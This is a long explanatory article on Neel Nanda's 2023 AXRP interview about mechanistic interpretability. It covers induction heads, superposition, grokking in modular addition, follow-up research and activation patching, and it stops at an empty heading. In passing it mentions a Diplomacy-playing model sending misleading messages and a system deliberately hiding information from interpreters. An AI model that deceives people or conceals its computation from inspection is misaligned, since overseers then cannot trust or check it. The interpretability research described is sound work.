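# Neel Nanda's 2023 AXRP interview on mechanistic interpretability

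## The interview and the ideas it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and internal activity. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task, but this doesn't tell them how the network does it. Interpretability is the study of what such systems have learned. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the mechanistic branch as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

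On 4 February 2023 the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) released *Mechanistic Interpretability with Neel Nanda*, a conversation between its host, Daniel Filan, and the researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda had studied at Cambridge, done several research internships, one of them with Filan, and then joined the AI company Anthropic to work with Chris Olah on reverse-engineering language models. By the time of the recording he had left Anthropic and was doing independent research and writing guides for newcomers. He was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He later ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering models.

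Filan and Nanda discuss three papers that Nanda co-wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), presents a mathematical description of the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, that lets researchers study its parts separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), follows one mechanism from very small transformers into much larger ones. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), analyses a tiny transformer that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. This last paper was still under review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, at the time of the interview.

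In the AXRP interview, Nanda claimed much of the credit for the modular-addition work, most of which he had done himself, and thanked his four co-authors. He called "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" "far and away the coolest" paper he had been involved in, but said that Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson had done far more of it than he had. Its contribution statement supports this, crediting Olah with developing the foundational ideas and discovering induction heads, and Nanda with improving the group's thinking about how attention heads combine. Nanda said he was even less involved in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", but he may have been too modest, since that paper lists him as one of three core research contributors.

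### Recovering an algorithm from a finished network

When Filan asked what mechanistic interpretability is, Nanda called the question "annoyingly fuzzy" and compared the field to reverse engineering software. A programmer writes source code, with named variables and readable steps. A compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that runs but that almost nobody can read. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work back towards something like the source. Nanda wants to do the same with a trained network by finding the steps it takes from input to output, where most people would settle for predicting the output well.

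The comparison is imperfect because no source code for a network ever existed, and it helps only if training tends to produce algorithms that a person could follow. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour*, Nanda (2024) called this assumption the core hypothesis of the field, and added that nothing in training pushes a model to make its algorithms legible. He also admitted that the hypothesis is very hard to falsify. If a researcher fails to understand a network, the network may be incomprehensible or the researcher may not be good enough yet.

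Filan asked Nanda whether mechanistic interpretability studies the finished network or the process that produced it. Nanda said that, to a first approximation, it studies only the finished network. The aim is to take one saved copy of the weights and understand it, even if that takes a great deal of time, and understanding training comes second. In his modular-addition work, he first worked hard to understand the final network, and the explanation of how it had developed during training then "just fell out". He allowed that a network might contain the equivalent of vestigial organs, parts that helped early in training but became redundant once the network learned a better algorithm, and that these would make no sense without the history. He knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

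### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, "nappies" is split into "n" and "appies". A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Training shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token at every position. Information can only move forwards through the text, so the prediction at any position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

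Elhage and colleagues begin with the simplest possible case, a transformer with no layers. It looks up the current token in a table, the embedding $W_E$, which gives a vector (a list of numbers). It then multiplies that vector by a second matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U W_E\, t$$

Here $t$ picks out the current token. The scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A model this small can learn only which tokens tend to follow which others, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

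A full transformer puts layers between the embedding and the unembedding. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token there. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back in, so the unembedding receives the original embedding plus the sum of every layer's output. The residual stream does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to write in different directions without overwriting each other. After ten layers, the vector at the position of the word "the" may have very little to do with "the", because earlier layers have used that position for something else.

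Layers come in two kinds. Nanda describes attention layers as moving information between positions, and MLP layers as then processing it.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weights. Take a destination position $i$ and an earlier (or the same) source position $j$, with residual vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The head computes a query from the destination, and a key and a value from the source:

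$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It takes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ for every source, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and softmax turns these numbers into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one (a scaling constant is left out here). The head then averages the values using those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination:

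$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Nanda explained a query as what a position is looking for and a key as what a position has to offer, though he warned that such explanations are just-so stories and that training need not produce weights that fit them. The algebra is more reliable. Doubling $W_K$ and halving $W_Q$ changes nothing, because only their product affects the attention weights, and the same holds for $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose product determines what is copied. A head therefore has two separate parts, one that determines where to copy from and one that determines what to copy. Any two destinations that attend to the same source get the same information from it, though the amounts can differ.

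An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and Nanda's example layer has 4,000 of them.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Nanda illustrated how the parts work together with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which a good model completes with "Paris". He said work by David Bau and Kevin Meng had given "reasonably suggestive evidence" for the outline of the process, and he conjectured the rest. In his account, the name is split into four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and attention heads copy the first three to the position of "Tower". Neurons there respond to the combination and write "is in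 Paris" into the residual stream. Later heads carry that information to the final "of", where the model predicts the next word.

"Is in Paris" is a feature, a property of the input that the network computes and represents. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so a later layer can detect it by projecting onto that direction. A circuit is a subset of the network's parameters that together carry out one identifiable task, such as turning those four tokens into the feature "this is the Eiffel Tower".

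Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would represent one feature. They had reason to expect this because the non-linear function acts on every neuron separately, so features with their own neurons do not interfere with each other. This often held in image models, but it often fails in language models. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that fires for poetry, card games and poker. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network fits in many more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap a little.

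The price is interference. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of feature directions $f_i$, each of length one and each multiplied by the strength $s_i$ with which that feature is present. Projecting onto feature $j$ then gives

$$s_j + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the right answer and the second is noise from the other features. With only two neurons and three features set at 120 degrees to one another, a feature at full strength registers as minus one half on each of the other two, which is a large error. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, and since most features are absent from most inputs (royalty is irrelevant to nearly every sentence), few terms in the sum are active at once. The network therefore benefits from representing more features than it has neurons, but this makes the neurons hard to interpret one by one.

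This is largely why Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers and studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Nanda explained the choice to Filan by saying that "MLPs are really hard." Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this left out a lot, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The induction head

The best-known circuit found in those attention-only models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow again. If a text mentions James Bond and the word "James" later reappears, "Bond" is a reasonable prediction because it followed "James" last time.

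A single head cannot do this. To predict "Bond", the head at the second "James" has to attend to the earlier "Bond", and what makes that position relevant is the word before it. Before any attention layer has run, the vector at "Bond" contains the word "Bond" and perhaps its place in the text, and nothing about James. So the circuit needs two heads in successive layers:

1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" attends from each position to the one before and copies across which token it found. The residual stream at "Bond" now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by James".
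2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "James" forms a query from the token "James". Its keys come from the marks that the first head left. The query matches the key at "Bond", and the head attends there.
3. The value at that position is just the token "Bond". The head copies it to the later "James" and so raises the logit for "Bond" as the next token.

Researchers call it composition when a head uses an earlier head's output, and the type depends on whether that output affects the later head's query, key or value. Here it is K-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the key. The query and value can be computed from the tokens alone.

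The procedure does not depend on the words being "James" and "Bond". Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and base their definition on this general form. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that following token's logit. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics cannot help predict them. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it includes heads that produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Nanda mentioned one such mechanism, in which a head finds the position of the earlier copy and then attends to the next position.

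He also pointed out that "James" is a rather poor example, because the first mention might have been followed by "said" or a comma, and repeating that would not help. Induction is more useful for longer repeats, as when the headline "Red cat found in Berkeley" appears again above the article. A repeat of "Red cat found in" makes the next word much easier to predict than a repeat of "in" alone, which is almost no help. For the model to use the longer match, earlier heads have to gather the last few words at the second "in", so that the query contains them (Q-composition), and the key at "Berkeley" has to record several preceding words instead of one.

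Filan quoted a statement from the first paper that small two-layer models often use only K-composition, from a single first-layer head. Nanda replied that the statement was "probably just wrong", and cited work by Redwood Research that he had not checked himself. That work, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests an explanation by replacing every input that is irrelevant according to the explanation with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before. The Redwood researchers used a two-layer attention-only model, and looked only at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. Feeding unrelated text to the model's two induction heads raised its prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. For each explanation, the researchers asked how much of this 0.053 increase they could avoid by replacing only the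 inputs that should be irrelevant.

The strict account recovered 35%. Tested one at a time, its claim about values scored 90%, its claim about keys 79% and its claim about queries only 51%, as expected if the query contains more than the current token. Allowing for the average behaviour of all the first-layer heads raised the total to 62%, and letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. A final version, also accounting for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token, reached 86%. These percentages are not true fractions, since the measure can go below zero or above 100, and they come from one small model. But Olah's correction to the first paper gives similar evidence. A software bug had hidden some of the composition in the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, and the corrected figure shows that two of its induction heads also rely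 on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Olsson and colleagues also use "fuzzy" to describe heads that match tokens that are similar but not identical. Nanda described one that attends from a word in an English sentence to whatever comes just after its counterpart in the French version. He guessed that the algorithm is the same, with the match made on meaning. He still considered the strict circuit correct and important, but "not necessarily the entirety of all that is going on".

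## Reverse-engineering a network that learned modular addition

The Redwood results show how hard it is to fully explain even one circuit in a small language model. Nanda's modular-addition project aimed to fully explain a network that does only one task. It began with a puzzle called grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A small network trained on part of an arithmetic table quickly memorises its examples but fails on the rest of the table. If training continues long enough on the same examples, the network suddenly gets the rest right too. Nanda told Filan on AXRP that he had no idea why this happened, but that the model was so small he ought to be able to reverse engineer it.

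Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and at the "=" the network produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer $c$. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. There are 12,769 possible pairs of $a$ and $b$, and the network trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, was AdamW with weight decay set to 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the error.

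The network soon got every training pair right. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%. In between, its predictions on unseen pairs were worse than random guesses. Nanda explained that a network has to learn to spread its probability evenly, as a random guesser does, and training doesn't teach this to a network that gets every training example right.

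### Addition by rotation

Nanda spent a week and a half studying the weights before he saw what the network was doing, and another week or two refining the explanation. The network represents each number as a rotation. It adds two numbers by combining their rotations, and because a full turn leads back to the starting point, sums wrap around as modular addition requires.

For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns the inputs into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. This is easier than it sounds, because the embedding table has to store only 113 values of each function. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two rotations:

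$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the output weights score each candidate $c$ by rotating backwards by $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. This last step is only a weighted sum, since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store. The middle step is the hard one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. An attention head can help because it multiplies an attention weight by a value. In two of the four heads, the attention weight and the value vary as waves of the same frequency, so the head's output contains the products used in the identity. The other two heads mostly amplify the embedding.

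For example, 100 + 30 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each unit is a rotation of 14/113 of a full turn, about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 140 degrees and 30 is at 258 degrees. These add up to 398 degrees, which is equivalent to 38 degrees, the angle for 17. The first identity gives the same result: $(-0.77)(-0.21) - (0.64)(-0.98) \approx 0.79$, the cosine of 38 degrees.

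So 17 scores 1. Unfortunately the wrong answer 25 scores about 0.9985, because eight steps at frequency 14 fall just short of a full turn. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, and to favour 17 over 25 by a hundred to one on this gap alone, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which weight decay discourages. The network instead adds up the scores from five key frequencies. With equal weights, they come out as follows:

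| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 | Score for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.9938 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.9904 | 0.9616 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.8187 | 0.3406 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.9861 | 0.9449 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.4177 | −0.6510 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The runners-up are now 33 and 1, which are each sixteen steps from 17 and tie at 2.59. The real network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally but works on the same principle. Nanda called the choice of frequencies basically arbitrary, and networks that started from other random weights learned different ones.

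### Testing the explanation

If this is what the network does, its logits should be close to a sum of five cosine terms, one $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ for each key frequency $w$. Nanda and colleagues fitted such a sum, with only five adjustable coefficients, to all 1.4 million logits, and it explained 95% of their variance. They also found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency explain more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

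A good fit could still miss what the network relies on, so the researchers also ablated (removed) parts of the computation. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, only ten directions in the neurons' activity should matter to the output, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. They measured the effect on the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss on unseen pairs, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

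This is unusually strong evidence because the predicted directions carry all the useful information, and the rest slightly harms performance. The explanation is less complete for individual neurons, since 79 of them don't fit a single frequency well.

### What happened before the jump

Because Nanda knew the final algorithm, he could look for it in earlier copies of the network. He built two progress measures, quantities meant to change steadily before the visible jump and to be causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, plus a constant, remain in the logits. It measures how well the new algorithm would do without interference. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on the new algorithm. Both calculations need the outputs for all 12,769 pairs at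 once, because a wave exists only across the whole table. Nanda called this "a kind of weird thing to do and reasonable to take issue with".

The measures divide training into three phases. The network memorises until epoch 1,400, with training loss and excluded loss falling together while restricted loss stays high. The circuit forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Training and test loss barely move during this phase, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. Cleanup runs from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removes the memorised solution and test loss suddenly drops. Nanda said that "the correct solution was there all along" and the network "just uncovered it". This slightly oversimplifies the process, since restricted loss also falls a good deal during cleanup, and Nanda acknowledged that circuit formation and cleanup are not perfectly separate.

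The total size of the weights fits the same account, since it falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup. These networks also did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

### Why the jump is sudden

Filan asked why the test loss drops suddenly if the circuit's formation and the fading of memorisation both happen gradually. Nanda said the paper had not rigorously answered this, but he offered guesses that he thought were probably correct.

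One guess was that the cleanup has a threshold. Memorisation helps the network on the training pairs, but weight decay penalises it. As the new circuit takes over, the memorised solution becomes less useful until the penalty outweighs the benefit, and each part removed may make the rest less useful too. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result in two-layer networks trained with a tenth of the labels deliberately wrong. With no weight decay, the networks fitted all the training data and got nothing right on the test. With a little, they generalised, and with five times as much they also stopped fitting the wrong labels. The paper's analysis treats weight decay as a threshold that a frequency must outgrow to survive in a neuron. This supports the idea that memorisation and weight decay compete, but it concerns which frequencies start to grow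 and doesn't show a late tipping point.

Another guess was that AdamW itself was responsible. It smooths the gradient over recent steps and rescales it, but applies weight decay without smoothing, so the two can fall out of step. Nanda believed that grokking also happened with plain gradient descent, though a collaborator, not he, had run that experiment. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) has since compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same Fourier-based algorithm, including one that replaces the usual gradient with signals from a feedback controller. The rules differed in how many neurons took part. With ordinary Adam it was the equivalent of about 154 out of 256, and equalising the size of the learning signal across neurons raised this to 254. AdamW's quirks therefore can't be necessary for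 grokking, though they may affect how abrupt it looks.

Nanda's third and most general guess was that all circuits form in phase transitions, appearing over a short stretch of training, because their parts are useful only together. A previous token head does little for induction without an induction head to use its output, and vice versa. If the random starting weights contain a faint version of both, each makes the other slightly more useful, so progress is slow at first and then fast. He compared the process to adjusting $x$ to make $x^2$ equal 1. Starting from 0.5, it is quick, but at 0.0001 the slope is almost zero, so $x$ grows slowly until it gets larger.

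Nanda had called this a "lottery ticket" effect, and Filan objected. In the lottery ticket paper, Frankle and Carbin train a network, pick out the weights that ended up largest, reset them to their starting values, delete the others and train again. The smaller network learns well. Filan pointed out that this doesn't show that the solution was in the network from the start, or that the smaller network learns the same thing as the full one, since the deleted weights would have influenced how the others changed. Nanda admitted that he had not read the paper properly when he first made the comparison. He restated the idea in terms of directions in weight space that reinforce one another, which Filan thought might be more plausible. As circumstantial evidence, Nanda said that the direction that ended up representing $\sin(15a)$ in the embedding was already more related to it at the start than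 he would have expected by chance, though he couldn't remember exactly which comparison he had made.

There is now a proof of something close to the restated idea. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how a single neuron comes to specialise in one frequency. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of a frequency in the neuron's input weights, $\beta$ its strength in the output weights, and $D$ the angle by which the two are out of step. Early in training, with modulus $p$,

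$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

Input and output weights make each other grow, and they grow faster when they are aligned. $D$ shrinks towards zero as this happens. Each frequency in the neuron goes through this process separately, and He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies start at equal strength, the one with the smallest initial $D$ very probably comes to dominate. So the random starting point does decide which frequency dominates, and the parts do reinforce each other.

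The proof covers only two-layer networks with no attention, whose neurons square their input, and it assumes starting weights so small that the network's output is still almost uniform. That assumption also answers Filan's worry about the other weights, because they have almost no influence while all the weights are this small. The most important limitation is that the network trains on every possible pair, so the theorem can't explain a sudden improvement on unseen pairs. Wang and colleagues add that He and colleagues assume from the outset that Fourier waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

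He and colleagues rely on experiments to explain grokking, using modulus 23 and training on three quarters of the pairs. Each neuron's main frequency was already emerging by the end of memorisation, and weight decay then pruned the other frequencies. Their network's weights kept growing while the test loss fell, whereas the weights in Nanda's network shrank. The balance between the two forces therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

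*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to explaining the suddenness itself. In its theory of two-layer networks with tiny starting weights, a neuron slowly turns towards a useful direction while the loss stays flat, then grows rapidly, and the loss drops. Applied to modular addition, the theory predicts that the network learns its frequencies one after another. This is good support for the phase-transition hypothesis in a simple case. However, the theory predicts drops in training loss, which in grokking is close to zero long before the jump. The mutual reinforcement of parts now has solid theoretical support, at least in small networks. The evidence for the late collapse of memorisation is mainly experimental, and Nanda's claim about circuits in general is still a conjecture.

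### Could the measures have predicted it?

Filan wondered whether this work would help anyone predict a rapid change in a model's abilities. A steadily falling measure gives little warning if nobody knows which circuit to measure or how far the measure has to fall. Nanda agreed: "I think it is just a correct criticism." He and his colleagues could define restricted and excluded loss only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, and they had no threshold at which the jump should occur. Their paper mentions a variant that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect. Researchers could use it without knowing the key frequencies in advance, but they would still need to know that frequencies matter.

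Nanda had tried to forecast the jump by extrapolating the main trends in the logits. From epoch 8,000, the method predicted grokking at about epoch 11,000, and it happened at about 10,500. But he was describing a hacky experiment from memory, and it worked only when he calculated the trends from all of training, including the part he was trying to predict. He hoped researchers might instead reverse-engineer a smaller model, or one trained on a simplified version of the task, and apply the resulting measure to the model they cared about. He regarded the measures as a proof of concept.

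### Other routes to the same answer

At the time of the interview, Nanda was mentoring a project that extended the algorithm to groups, a class of mathematical systems with examples such as modular addition and the ways of shuffling a set of objects. Chughtai and colleagues published the work later in 2023. They described the learned circuits in terms of group representations, which have the same role as rotations in the modular addition algorithm, but found that networks learn different representations, in different orders, from run to run.

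The same year, Zhong and colleagues argued that even modular addition has more than one solution. They named Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and described another, the "pizza", in networks whose attention is fixed and uniform. The pizza simply adds the two points on the circle:

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb)$$

This vector points halfway between $a$ and $b$, so its direction carries information about the sum without any multiplication. But its length depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. Different frequencies put different pairs on opposite sides, so when the vector for one frequency is too short to be useful, those for other frequencies can still provide the information.

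In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that tiny networks learn unrelated algorithms for modular addition. If they did, studying them would be unlikely to yield general lessons about larger networks. The researchers examined all the neurons of one frequency together, including those in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and they formed the same disc as in the pizza network. The team concludes that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes what the clock and pizza networks have in common. Each group of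 neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from several remainders. In the worked example above, frequency 14 alone cannot separate 17 from 25, but the frequencies together can.

The dispute is about the middle of Nanda's algorithm, where the network combines $a$ and $b$. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the inputs to the neurons are mostly sums of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, and the neurons' non-linearity must do more of the multiplying than Nanda's account suggests. The dispute doesn't affect the beginning and end of the algorithm, with waves in the embedding and $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ in the logits. It remains unresolved, since Sager and colleagues still treat the pizza as a separate algorithm and report that none of their networks learned it.

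### Do language models add this way?

Nanda was keen to know whether large language models use some version of his algorithm for ordinary addition. He had seen hints of it in a one-layer transformer trained on base-10 addition. He thought a model might add modulo 10, or modulo 100 if its tokens hold two digits, with a carry "shoved in the mix". He said that if large language models do use the algorithm, it would be strong evidence that toy models are worth studying.

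Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, took up the question in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a helix, a straight line combined with circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

To test whether the models use this structure, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the internal state for the right one. At the best layer, patching in the true state raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 on average, compared with 7.21 for a helix fitted to that state and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$,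 and later layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm. The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. Finding $a+b$ on a helix shows how the model represents the answer, but the model could compute it without multiplying sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced individual components in detail only in GPT-J, and the helix did worse than a standard statistical baseline on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. There are also rival accounts. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb held in particular neurons. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work by Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal digit, which would explain why models often get a single digit wrong.

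In the most direct follow-up, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle, which would suit modular addition. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and copying in the other direction tended to produce 14. Even when the model got the month wrong, it had often computed the right sum first.

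The addition itself does resemble Nanda's network. At layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, form clusters that each handle one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. So a real language model also uses waves, with different neurons handling different frequencies, but it uses them for base-10 addition rather than the wrap-around arithmetic that the toy network learned.

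How far this generalises is uncertain. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how text is split into tokens determines whether Fourier structure appears, and that models with similar number representations can use them differently. Adding long numbers also requires the carry that Nanda mentioned, which a circle of remainders does not provide. *Close enough?* (2026) describes Wen and colleagues' account that ten-digit additions tend to be off by one because noise pushes the carry signal across a digit boundary.

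## Finding a circuit, testing it and getting started

Nanda could examine every weight of the modular-addition network and run it on every possible input. A language model is far too large for that, so he looks for the few parts that matter for one behaviour on one kind of sentence. On AXRP, he described starting with one interpretable thing, ideally two, and working out how the model gets from one to the other. The obvious candidates are the input and the output. He said the output end had often been easier in language models.

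Filan doubted that outputs are always interpretable, since a model playing Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, may send messages that don't mean what they seem to. Nanda replied that he needed only the words themselves. Training grades the model on its output, so the logit for the token "Daniel" has to relate to "Daniel", while nothing in training requires an activation in the middle of the model to mean anything in particular. Even if a model produced gibberish, he could ask why the logit for "flurgle" was higher than that for "blurble" and look for the parts responsible.

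He applies the same reasoning inside the model. The embedding squeezes the whole vocabulary into a much smaller number of dimensions, and Nanda treats the contents of such bottlenecks as compressed nonsense. He would rather study the paths between meaningful things, namely input tokens, attention patterns, MLP activations and output logits. Filan worried that there are too many paths to study, and that ignoring the bottleneck throws information away. Nanda agreed that nobody could interpret every path, and guessed that the lost information was mostly noise. He admitted that this approach would miss anything a system deliberately hid in the bottleneck.

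All this works best when a few heads, neurons or directions perform the computation and the rest don't matter for the sentence being studied. Nanda said researchers are much worse at understanding computation that is spread out.

### Four ways to sort techniques

Nanda distinguishes general techniques from specific ones. The logit lens is a general technique that applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. This often gives a decent early guess at the next token. An example of a specific technique is the test for previous token heads, which measures each head's average attention to the previous position.

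He also separates exploration from confirmation. During exploration, researchers are confused and want ideas quickly, so crude plots and subjective judgements are fine. Once they have a definite hypothesis about a circuit, they need a stricter test that could prove it wrong.

Techniques also range from rigorous to merely suggestive, and from automatable to laborious. The test for previous token heads is so easy to automate that Nanda wanted someone to run many such tests on open models and publish a wiki entry for every head. But most of the work was still manual. He wanted to automate what he would do with 1,000 hours on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, but said the field was not close to that.

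### Activation patching

Nanda's example of a rigorous technique was activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. He illustrated it with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save all its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
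3. See how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for every other activation of interest.

A convenient measure is the logit difference:

$$D = \text{logit(Paris)} - \text{logit(Rome)}$$

Suppose $D$ is −4 on the Colosseum sentence and +4 on the Eiffel Tower sentence. If patching one activation raises $D$ from −4 to +2, that activation accounts for three quarters of the gap.

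Nanda said that most patches make no difference, while a few make an enormous one. In the early layers, the important activation is at the last token of "Colosseum". Over a band of later layers, the information moves to the last token of the sentence, after which the activations at "Colosseum" no longer matter.

Patching is more selective than deleting an activation, which disrupts everything the activation contributes, including the information that the sentence is in English. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of the other sentence determines what a patch can find. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates where it processes the language. Patching reveals only what differs between the two sentences, so comparing Angela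 Merkel with Joe Biden, for instance, won't reveal a component that recognises political leaders in general.

The direction of the patch matters too. Researchers can copy activations from a "clean" run, where the model gives the answer they are studying, into a "corrupted" run to see what restores the answer, or copy corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron is enough to bring it back, but restoring the head alone isn't, because the word "Peace" is still missing. When two components can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one works, and corrupting only one changes nothing.

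Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

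### How the simpler tools mislead

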